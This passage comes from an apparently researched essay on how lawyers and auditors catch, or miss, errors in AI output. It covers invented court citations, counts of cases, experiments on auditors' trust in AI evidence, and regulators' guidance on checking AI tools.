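None of these studies compared professionals who knew how AI fails with similar professionals who did not. An employer considering AI-literacy training for its experts therefore has little direct evidence of how many more errors the training would help them catch. A trial could measure this by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of a group and then testing everyone on the same mix of right and wrong advice.

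A course could cheaply teach experts to form an opinion before looking at the AI's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. The effect was particularly strong when doctors first saw an explanation from a language model. But forming an opinion first protects only partly against AI errors. All the dermatology doctors had recorded their own answers first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted with a wrong one.

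## Lawyers and invented court cases

Lawyers keep filing documents that cite decisions no court ever made, though they should find these easy to catch. They are trained to look for weak points in an argument, and they work against opponents who gain from exposing their mistakes. Their citations name each decision and say where to find it, so anyone with access to a legal database can look it up within minutes. Doctors have no test that simple for checking a chatbot's diagnosis.

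The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. A man was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to find decisions that supported him. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the man's lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented decisions.

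Willison (2025), a software developer, had expected the publicity to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. By May 2025 there were 116 known instances in 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started collecting such cases in April 2025. His database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

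Most people who submit invented court cases are representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in October, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of a collection of confirmed and suspected cases to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers.

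These shares can't show whether legal training helps, because nobody knows how many documents each group writes with AI. Lee warns against reading the shares as error rates.

The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. Some of this increase reflects wider use of AI. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford study of the documents that open lawsuits. In one Californian county, the estimated share of lawyers' documents written with AI help rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. Judges and opponents have probably also become quicker to suspect AI when they can't find a case.

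The worldwide quarterly count has started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, but that figure will grow. He mainly credits the fall to better AI models and tools, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people are checking more carefully. The figures don't separate lawyers from people representing themselves, so the trend for lawyers may be different.

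### Small firms, large firms and judges

Most of the lawyers in these cases work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. They involved 129 law firms and government offices:

| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 9% |
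| Government offices | 2 | 2% |

We would also need to know what share of litigators (lawyers who handle court cases) work in small firms to tell whether those firms are worse at catching errors. If it were 90%, lawyers at small firms would be no more likely than those at large firms to appear in the sample, but if it were 75%, they would be about three times as likely. Pfefferkorn doesn't give this figure, but describes the US profession as "dominated by small and solo practices". A good part of small firms' 90% share of the sample may therefore reflect where lawyers work.

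Small firms could still find it harder to catch these errors. They have fewer people to check a document, and some can't afford a full research subscription, which was one of the difficulties in *Mata*. But large firms have made the same mistake, including two in the sample, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, which each have more than 1,000 lawyers. In 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the country's most prestigious firms, apologised for AI errors in a bankruptcy brief, according to the newsletter *AI Briefing · Legal Edition*.

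Judges have made this mistake too. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew faulty orders. They later explained that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Some lawyers repeat the mistake even after someone has pointed it out. Five lawyers appeared more than once in Pfefferkorn's sample, including one with four cases in 30 days. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court penalised a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a justice noted that he had then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

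Most of the lawyers in the sample appeared only once. They may have learned to check, stopped using AI for research, or made further mistakes that nobody has noticed.

### Who noticed the errors

Every lawyer's case in the database involves an error that the lawyer missed or never looked for before filing. The database leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody ever noticed, which makes it impossible to calculate a catch rate. Suppose 400 documents with invented cases come to light in a year. If AI had put invented cases into 1,000 drafts by lawyers, the lawyers would have caught them in at most 60% of the drafts. If it had put them into 40,000, the lawyers could have caught 99%.

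Lawyers may be no more careless than other professionals. Their errors are comparatively easy to track because court proceedings are public, according to Scientific American. An invented source in a consultant's report may never reach anyone with a reason to look it up.

Opposing lawyers and judges caught the errors in Pfefferkorn's sample. Courts have sometimes ordered the lawyer at fault to pay the opponents for finding such errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes two such orders. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI.

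However, opposing lawyers don't report everything. In a 2025 case, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a document misquoted a source, cited one that didn't support the point, or relied on decisions from the wrong jurisdiction. The judge waited to see how the opposing lawyers would respond, and they flagged one invented quotation. They may have noticed other problems and chosen not to mention them, but a judge who relied on the lawyers alone would have heard about only one of the eight.

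An opposing lawyer who also relies on AI may be a weaker check on AI errors. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after discovering that both sides had used AI.

### Real cases that say something else

Looking up a case exposes only the most obvious errors. AI can also alter a quotation from a real decision, or cite the decision for something it doesn't say. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a misdescribed case passes a search in KeyCite, a tool for checking whether a decision is still good law. A lawyer who skims the case may even find that it deals with a related subject.

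| Error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The decision doesn't exist | Looking up its name and number |
| The quotation is false | Searching the decision for the exact words |
| A later court overturned the decision | Checking how later courts treated it |
| The decision doesn't support the point | Reading the relevant part and understanding it |
| The law is right but the argument hurts the client | Knowing the client's case |

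These checks take very different amounts of time. If a document cites 30 decisions, looking them up takes an hour at two minutes each, while reading the relevant part of each takes ten hours at 20 minutes each.

In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, one lawyer described asking AI research tools questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable and cited cases, but often misdescribed them.

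The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how such errors can survive a correction. In January 2026, five days after the plaintiffs filed a brief, the defendants' lawyers pointed out that it contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to the judge's order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements.

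For instance, the corrected brief still cited a real decision for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf usually have a financial stake in it, but the decision was about someone using company money for personal benefit. The lawyer insisted that his sources were real and supported his argument. They did exist, but this one did not support the point he cited it for.

Errors of this kind may now be a large part of the problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's February observation that the problem often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. As models invent fewer cases, the remaining errors will be harder to find with a quick search.

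### How often legal research tools are wrong

Companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell AI tools that retrieve real legal documents before writing an answer. This should reduce fabrication, but the tools can still misread what they retrieve. Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools and found that they hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). General chatbots did much worse in another early test, in which Dahl and colleagues asked them about federal court cases in 2024. Their hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

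Both sets of figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the models behind these tools have improved so much. Court records show that the newer legal products still make mistakes, but they don't show how often. Vaquill found 117 US cases that named the AI tool a lawyer had used. About 57 involved ChatGPT or other GPT models, and roughly 30 to 40 involved products sold to lawyers. In one of these, decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. Someone would need to repeat Magesh's test on the current version of such a tool for lawyers to know how closely to check it.

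### Experiments with lawyers and law students

No published experiment seems to have given practising lawyers a mixture of sound and faulty AI citations and counted how many of each they rejected. The existing experiments measure other things, mostly with students.

Harasta, Novotná and Savelka came closest to studying lawyers' suspicion of AI. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), they asked 75 lawyers and law students to judge the correctness and language of legal documents. Participants preferred the documents they believed a person had written. This preference looks like algorithm aversion and doesn't mean they would have found an error. The programmers who looked longer at code labelled as AI-written showed no sign of reading it more closely either.

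Other researchers have measured how AI affects the quality and speed of legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises two of these experiments:

- Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments. Access to GPT-4 saved them a lot of time but changed the quality of their work little or not at all.
- Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students work with the documents that open lawsuits. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

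Highlighting may have worked better because it sends the reader to the original words. To check a summary, the reader has to find the relevant passage first.

The same paper reports a randomized trial of an AI assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. The assistant highlighted passages and cited its sources, and people using it were faster and more accurate. That is good evidence that the assistant helps, but people can become more accurate overall while still following an automated aid's mistakes, as Skitka's students did.

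Schwarcz and colleagues did count invented material in a randomized trial published in 2025. Law students completed several legal tasks with no AI, with an AI research tool that retrieved legal sources, or with OpenAI's o1-preview model. Work done with the research tool contained about as much invented material as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. The finished work doesn't show how many inventions the students had removed, so there is no way to calculate a catch rate from this trial either.

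In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) found that those who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. This fits the Berlin experiments, in which people checked more after seeing an aid fail. But the cause could also run the other way, because students who check more will find more invented citations.

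Warning people about an error doesn't always make them check for it. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made students check its summaries more, but had no significant effect on how often they checked its mathematics. Some said they had trusted it with mathematics from the start, and others blamed the time limit.

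### Why lawyers don't look the cases up

**Lawyers had no habit of checking that a case exists.** Before chatbots, they found cases in books and databases, so they rarely had to wonder whether a case was real. They learned to ask whether it was still good law and whether it supported the argument. In Hogarth's terms, this is a wicked learning environment, because years of research taught lawyers nothing about a kind of error they now have to catch. Pfefferkorn found that many lawyers in her sample hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong.

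Ignorance of the risk explained invented citations better in 2023 than it does now. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained in February that the problem had grown despite "numerous news stories" and courses for lawyers. Brinsa reports that the lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led training on AI. More than 200 of the firm's employees had completed training in AI ethics, and its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. The lawyer knew about the risk but filed the brief without checking the citations himself.

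Lawyers work to deadlines, and Pfefferkorn describes how many also deal with heavy caseloads, health problems and too little support. These pressures can explain why they don't spend ten hours reading 30 decisions. They are a weaker excuse for not spending an hour looking them up, unless the document arrives at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which one lawyer received the document that late. He took responsibility for the errors anyway, and the judge fined only his two colleagues.

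**Delegation.** In *Leiske*, the senior lawyer left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and didn't recheck them. The two federal judges had relied on drafts from their staff. When work is shared this way, each person can reasonably think that someone else has checked the citations or will check them. The person who signs the document may also not know which parts came from AI.

A lawyer usually learns that a cited case is invented only after filing, when an opponent or a judge points it out publicly. This can happen within days, as in *Leiske*, but the penalty there took ten months. If nobody notices the error, the lawyer may win and conclude that the tool works well. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won their dispute over legal fees despite the faulty brief.

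Lawyers also have a reason to defend the error, because the feedback is public. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a lawyer's opponent found six invented cases in the opening brief. The lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and cited more invented cases, bringing the total to 23. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who told a court he had filed a draft by mistake and did not disclose that the errors came from AI.

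Delegation and the lack of a habit of checking citations are probably the main reasons lawyers file invented cases. Lawyers don't need much skill to discover that a case doesn't exist, so better legal training wouldn't solve that problem. Their training matters more when they have to judge whether a real decision supports the argument.

### Penalties and rules

Courts' responses vary widely. Of the 587 cases involving US lawyers that Vaquill counted, about a fifth led to a professional sanction, such as a suspension. Just over a quarter involved a payment, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a case in which two of three appeal judges only reminded a lawyer to take care, while the third wanted a penalty.

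The median payment of $3,000 gives lawyers little financial reason to read every case. At $300 an hour, ten hours of reading costs as much as that payment, and most documents would probably have escaped a penalty anyway. An hour spent looking up the case names costs only $300. Lawyers may worry far more about public embarrassment, a suspension or losing a client than about the money.

The database can't show whether penalties work. Cases involving lawyers increased while penalties became more common, but AI use increased too. When the overall count began to fall, the models were also improving. The accountability experiments with pilots give little reason to expect much from threats alone.

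Penalties may do more to encourage honesty. Several judges have written that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the mistake promptly. The Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 penalty in February 2026 and thought the amount would probably have been lower if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a lawyer told the court himself that AI had put errors into a brief, and Judge Choe-Groves decided not to sanction him. Lawyers who expect leniency for admitting errors have a reason to keep looking for them after they file.

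Making lawyers pay for their opponents' checking could also help, because it rewards the people best placed to find errors. But opponents find the errors only after the document is filed, when a judge may already have read it.

Some courts have introduced rules about checking sources. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 state rule that requires lawyers to verify that their sources "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers in federal court already vouch for their legal arguments when they sign a filing, and the Fifth Circuit considered a separate certificate for AI but decided against it. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court could require lawyers to declare that they understand AI's limits, but predicts that some would sign and still file invented cases. A lawyer can sign such a declaration without opening the cited decisions.

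Software can now do the simplest check, which is to look for invented references. Charlotin has built a tool for this, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free ones from the non-profit Free Law Project. Courts could run every document through such a tool on arrival, which would catch invented cases without relying on anyone's habit of checking.

To catch misdescribed cases, a court could require lawyers to quote the passage they rely on beside each important claim. A lawyer would have to open the decision to do that, and the opponent and the judge could compare the claim with the passage in seconds. The lawyer in *Leiske* couldn't have met this requirement, because no passage supported his claim.

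## Auditors and the duty to be skeptical

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give investors a fair picture of its finances. The company prepares the accounts, supplies most of the evidence and pays the auditor's fee. A lawyer's opponents have good reason to look up the cases the lawyer cites, but an auditor may be the only outsider who questions the value managers put on their own company's assets.

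Auditing standards make professional skepticism a formal duty, requiring auditors to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically. If a manager says that a warehouse holds $5 million of stock, for example, the auditor goes and counts some of it, however honest the manager seems. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), adopted a new standard on auditors' general responsibilities in May 2024, according to the SEC (2024), which supervises it. Doctors, pilots and programmers have no equivalent rule, so if a duty to doubt helps protect people from confident AI errors, auditors should be unusually good at catching them.

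### Learning to doubt

Auditors learn much of their judgement on the job. Holmstrom and Peters point out in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality* that this learning begins with early-career tasks that are also prime candidates for automation. A junior who spends a year matching invoices to payments learns what a normal invoice looks like. If AI does the matching, the same junior may later have to review its work without that knowledge.

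Some international firms have also tried to teach skepticism directly. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey's *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback* describes how these firms gave staff a questionnaire that measures skepticism as a personality trait, told them their scores and urged low scorers to be more skeptical. This might make auditors readier to ask questions, but it doesn't help them decide which of 10,000 transactions to examine.

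### What auditors find out afterwards

Auditors get good feedback on some of their work. If a company's books show that a customer owes it $40,000, the auditor can write to the customer and may have an answer within days. But much of a modern balance sheet is estimates, such as what a patent is worth or how many loans will go bad. Suppose a bank expects to lose $50 million on its loans and loses $80 million over the next three years. The estimate may have been too low from the start, or it may have been reasonable until a recession arrived, so the auditor who approved it learns little from the result. This is one reason to expect auditors to be skilled at only some of their tasks, as Kahneman and Klein found among experts generally.

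Auditors get even worse feedback on fraud. An auditor who investigates a suspicious payment finds out whether the suspicion was justified, but a fraud that the auditor misses may never be discovered.

Auditors get most of their feedback from people who read their files. Senior colleagues review the files during the audit, and a regulator may inspect some of them later. The PCAOB mainly measures the share of inspected audits in which it believes the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. An inspector can therefore criticise an audit even if the accounts were correct, or pass a well-documented one even if they were wrong. Inspections help auditors learn what a good file looks like, but not necessarily whether they reached the right answer.

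Even this measure can be hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) examines results for the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of these firms' inspected audits in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

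The firms may have improved. EY has credited its improvement to simpler, more standardised audits and investment in training. But the post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, though it describes this as speculation. The PCAOB was under pressure. CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025) reports that a House committee had backed a plan to abolish it, and that its chair had resigned at the request of the head of the SEC. An auditor whose firm does better in an inspection can't easily tell whether colleagues are doing better audits or inspectors are expecting less.

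### The bank and the AI specialist

The best-known experiment on auditors and AI tested whether auditors would accept AI advice that contradicted their client. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) asked auditors to judge a bank's estimate of its loan losses. An earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail and analyses the answers of 170 senior associates at the four largest firms, who had an average of four years' experience in public accounting.

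Each auditor played the role of leading the audit of a fictional bank, Heartland National Bank. A bank sets aside an allowance for loans it doesn't expect to recover in full. The allowance counts as a cost, so a smaller one means higher profits. Its size depends partly on the property borrowers have pledged, because the bank can sell that property if they stop paying.

The case went as follows:

1. Property prices had risen quickly, so the bank's valuations were out of date. Both the bank and the audit firm adjusted them upwards, but the bank adjusted them more.
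2. The audit firm had consulted three property price indices. The bank had used only the two that gave the highest values.
3. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.
4. The bank's managers said they were confident in their method and preferred not to change anything.
5. The auditor proposed an adjustment.

Some auditors read that the firm's evidence came from its in-house valuation specialists, and others read that it came from Amadeus, the firm's own AI system. The evidence and the description of its accuracy and reliability were identical. The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its property values. In one version it applied detailed market data uniformly, and in the other its loan officers and credit analysts used their judgement and a variety of methods.

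| How the bank updated property values | Average adjustment, evidence from human specialists | Average adjustment, evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market data, applied uniformly | $19.8 million (71% of the difference) | $11.2 million (40%) |
| Staff judgement, various methods | $22.1 million (79%) | $19.9 million (71%) |

When the bank's method looked systematic, auditors proposed adjustments that were $8.6 million smaller if the contrary evidence came from AI. The source of the evidence made no significant difference when the bank relied on staff judgement.

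This is algorithm aversion. The AI's output contradicted the managers, who had chosen price indices that made their profits look better. Auditors who doubted the AI ended up closer to the managers' figure. Their distrust can look like skepticism, but they were less skeptical of their client, which is the opposite of what the standards intend.

The auditors rated the systematic method as better evidence whether the opposing view came from people or from AI, and they didn't rate the bank's evidence more highly when AI contradicted it. But the method's higher ratings led to smaller adjustments only when the opposing view came from AI. One possible reason is mental effort. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence specificity and auditors’ heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists*, suggest that auditors use the human or non-human source as a shortcut, particularly when they aren't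 thinking hard about the evidence.

Distrusting Amadeus may also have been more reasonable than it looks. Only 4% of the auditors had worked with AI on an audit. On average, they agreed that their firm considered the source credible (5.9 out of seven for the specialists and 5.6 for the AI), but they were rating the firm's opinion rather than their own. A careful person might well want more than an employer's assurance before relying on an unfamiliar system.

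The evidence that the bank's method mattered is also weaker than the table suggests. The draft's analysis excludes 29 auditors who couldn't correctly say where the firm's evidence came from or how the bank had made its estimate. When they are included, the difference between the two rows is not significant (p = 0.16, even on a one-sided test). The published article reports smaller adjustments when the evidence came from AI, "particularly" when the bank used relatively objective inputs.

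The experiment also has no right answer against which to judge an adjustment such as $28 million. The figures show that the two groups of auditors treated the same evidence differently, but not how far either group was from the truth.

### Getting auditors to trust AI more

Later experiments looked at what makes auditors more willing to use a machine's evidence. Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, two of the researchers behind the bank experiment, compared static algorithms with adaptive ones, which learn from new information. According to Gies Business' *Study* (2025), experienced auditors evaluated a patent's value in one experiment, and people with business degrees did so in another. Each participant saw one type of algorithm, and the researchers varied how uncertain the value was.

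In both experiments, people relied more on the adaptive algorithm when the value was very uncertain, but the type of algorithm mattered much less when uncertainty was lower. The preference makes sense if conditions keep changing, but what an auditor learned last year about an adaptive algorithm's mistakes may no longer apply. Ulla concluded that a firm's description of its system can significantly influence how much people rely on it. A firm could therefore increase trust in its system without improving it.

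Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing*, think some auditors reject AI because it threatens their sense of being experts. Many experienced auditors built their careers on technical accounting, but their firms now praise digital skills. In the study, highly experienced auditors generally ranked analytical thinking and problem solving near the top of their own skills, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom.

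The auditors then wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills. Next, they judged a discount rate, the percentage a company uses to convert future income into a value today. Small changes in the rate matter a great deal. A payment of $10 million due in ten years is worth about $5.6 million today at 6% but only $4.6 million at 8%. A valuation specialist pointed out that the managers had proposed an aggressive rate. The specialist's conclusion was the same for every auditor, but for some it had relied more heavily on AI.

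Moone (2026) reports in *Study* that the team recruited auditors from several major firms in the Netherlands and had them work with pen and paper to avoid distractions. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave a specialist's advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent, but those who had written about their strongest skills did not. A second experiment added a neutral group who wrote about their commute, and auditors who had written about their strongest skills gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did.

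The writing exercise might help a firm whose staff ignore good advice. But it worked by making auditors more receptive, and the experiments used only good advice. If the specialist's AI had been wrong, the exercise might have made auditors more likely to follow its advice. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiments with some bad advice and see whether the exercise led auditors to reject more or less of it.

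### Trusting automated work too much

Auditors can also trust automated tools too much. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less skeptical when they relied on work done by automated tools than when a member of their team had done the same work. Encouraging them to argue against claims reduced the effect. Peters found no evidence that using automation made them less vigilant on the next task.

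This seems to contradict the bank experiment, where auditors gave the machine too little weight. The two results may be consistent if auditors respond partly to how much trouble an answer will cause. Accepting finished work lets the auditor move on, while accepting evidence against a client's figures means arguing with the client. Auditors might then trust a machine more when its answer makes the audit easier. No experiment has tested this directly.

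People may also ask fewer questions about a tool they didn't help make. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment with 173 auditors. All saw the results of a data test in which most of a company's sales figures looked normal but one section suggested possible fraud. Some auditors played the role of someone who had developed the test, and others played the role of someone who had inherited it.

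| Where the test came from | Auditors who wanted more work done |
|---|---|
| They had developed it | 54% |
| Someone else had, and a memo explained how | 34% |
| Someone else had, with no memo | 26% |

In *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues examined how auditors responded when a test found a genuine warning sign. Nearly three quarters of those who inherited the test without a memo didn't follow the sign up. A memo helped, but it closed less than a third of the gap between auditors who inherited the test and those who developed it. The researchers attribute the lack of follow-up to a lack of psychological ownership, the feeling that a tool is one's own. That could be a wider problem with AI, because few auditors will build the systems they use.

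None of these experiments measured how well auditors catch a wrong AI output. The bank and discount-rate experiments tested whether auditors used good evidence from AI, Peters compared how skeptical they were, and the data-test experiment measured whether they followed up a correct warning. No published experiment seems to have measured auditors' catch rate and false-alarm rate by giving them a mixture of right and wrong AI outputs and counting how many of each they rejected.

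The newer study that Holmstrom and Peters plan won't fill this gap. They propose to have some auditors do a loan-loss task themselves and others ask generative AI to do it, then test whether using AI reduces motivation and worsens judgement on a later task. They deliberately chose a loan-loss task that AI can complete without human help.

Researchers could feasibly test auditors with an AI-written risk assessment that contains errors. Fortune (2024) describes a similar field experiment by Accenture and MIT, in which 140 research professionals used a tool that added "speedbumps" to AI text to make them think more carefully and notice errors.

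Such an assessment can go wrong in ways that take knowledge to spot. In ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms*, an informal 2025 test by a British accounting institute, Claude rated the risk in one audit as low. It cited "no significant history of misstatements", although nobody had given it any information about past ones. It also overlooked a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff, which can point to weak controls. Today's models may avoid these mistakes, but Claude's report looked polished, and to see the problem a reviewer would have needed to know the client and what staff turnover can mean.

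### What regulators and firms know

Regulators have worried more about auditors trusting AI too much than too little. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech from late 2025, a PCAOB board member warned that AI could erode auditors' critical thinking and skepticism. The speaker gave a personal view, and the evidence came from university students, who put in less mental effort and reasoned less well when they used language models instead of ordinary search. The board's acting chair, George Botic, also raised overreliance in December, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, while crediting AI with improving risk assessment and freeing auditors to concentrate on judgement.

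Others at the PCAOB worried about discouraging a useful technology. *Leading with Clarity* (2025), another PCAOB speech to the same advisory group, argued that the board must not be the one regulator that did so by accident. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that by May 2026 dozens of public letters were urging the board to act on threats to audit quality, with AI near the top of the list.

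Neither side can settle the argument without measurements, and firms had few. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the six largest UK firms how they approve and monitor automated tools. Its *Thematic Review* (2025) reports that none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. Only two listed a tool's limitations in the forms for approving it, and others left this to training and guidance. The firms described their processes in 2024 and were already planning changes, so some may measure more now.

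Better measurement could well show that AI helps. Holmstrom and Peters cite a 2022 study by Fedyk and colleagues, which found that investing in AI improved audit quality and reduced fees. But auditors could still be missing many of the AI's errors, just as radiologists can find more cancers with AI and still overlook those it leaves unmarked.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives firms more detailed advice on checking AI. It lists five kinds of faulty output: invented information, omissions, distortions, bad reasoning and inconsistencies. It recommends teaching staff about automation bias and telling them if a tool tends to sound confident when it is wrong. Reviewers may also need to form their own view to compare with the AI's output.

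One example in the guidance is a tool that summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The auditor still has to read the minutes, and uses the summary to decide where to concentrate. This is a sensible safeguard against omissions, which a reader can't find from the summary alone. But it means the summary saves much less time than it could, so firms will be tempted to relax the safeguard as the tools improve. The guidance allows lighter review of a tool that has done consistently well in testing.

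The guidance also proposes that tools explain how they reached an output, so that auditors don't misinterpret it. This may be less helpful, because explanations can also make people trust bad information more, as they did with the pilots in Dorneich's experiment. A firm that adds explanations should test whether they help its auditors catch more errors.

ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that audit firms and the individuals in charge of audits remain accountable for the quality of the work, whatever tools they use.

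Accountants are wary of AI. The Scottish accounting institute ICAS (2026) commissioned a year-long study of one medium-sized British firm, with surveys of more than 200 professionals and 50 interviews. It found that 72% worried that generative AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. Although 74% said it made their tasks faster, only 22% reported a substantial increase in how much work they got done. Time spent checking the output might explain some of the difference. But the survey measured how worried people were, and the bank experiment shows that wariness of AI can push an auditor towards the wrong answer.

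A firm with plenty of audit expertise can still let simple errors through. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that contained apparent AI errors. Thorbecke (2025), in *AI Slop Is Coming for the Workplace*, quotes a senator who said the A$440,000 report misquoted a judge and cited references that did not exist. As with invented citations in court, someone could have found these errors by looking up the sources.

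The report was consulting work, so it is weak evidence of how well Deloitte's auditors check AI. Auditing standards didn't apply, and the people who wrote and reviewed it may never have worked on an audit. But the case does suggest that a firm can't rely on its general culture of review to catch AI errors. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* goes further and says that traditional reviews are failing to catch AI mistakes. It assumes that someone reviewed such documents before publication, but too loosely. Yet nobody may have checked the references at all, in which case a stricter review method would have helped only if someone had used it.

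### Paying for doubt

Auditors also learn from how their supervisors react. Suppose an extra check takes ten hours, costs $200 an hour, and uncovers a serious misstatement one time in 20. The firm spends an average of $40,000 for each misstatement it finds, which is cheap compared with approving accounts that are wrong by $28 million. But 19 times out of 20, the auditor has gone over budget and annoyed the client without finding anything.

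A supervisor who judges extra checks by what they find will be unhappy with most of them. In a 2016 study, Joseph Brazel, who also worked on the data-test experiment, and other colleagues found that supervisors gave auditors lower ratings when a justified extra check turned up no misstatement. An auditor who gets several such ratings may reasonably conclude that skepticism is unwelcome in practice, even though it is officially required.

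AI could make this worse. When an output turns out to be correct, the auditor has nothing to show for the time spent checking it, and this will happen more often as the tools improve. Auditors may also use a sophisticated tool to justify the answer their supervisor seems to want. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which some auditors heard a supervisor complain that staff had been too sensitive to signs that an asset had lost value. These auditors were more inclined to expect a good rating from the supervisor for reaching the client's preferred conclusion when a more sophisticated tool was available. When the supervisor complained that staff had not been sensitive enough, the tool's sophistication did not affect auditors' judgment.

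Threatening auditors with penalties for missed errors wouldn't necessarily correct this. Missed errors often come to light years later, if at all, while a complaint about an overspent budget arrives the same month. An occasional bonus for a check that finds nothing may not help much either, if auditors expect their next supervisor to care only about the budget. A firm could instead have supervisors rate an extra check solely on the auditor's reasons for making it, before anyone knows what it found.
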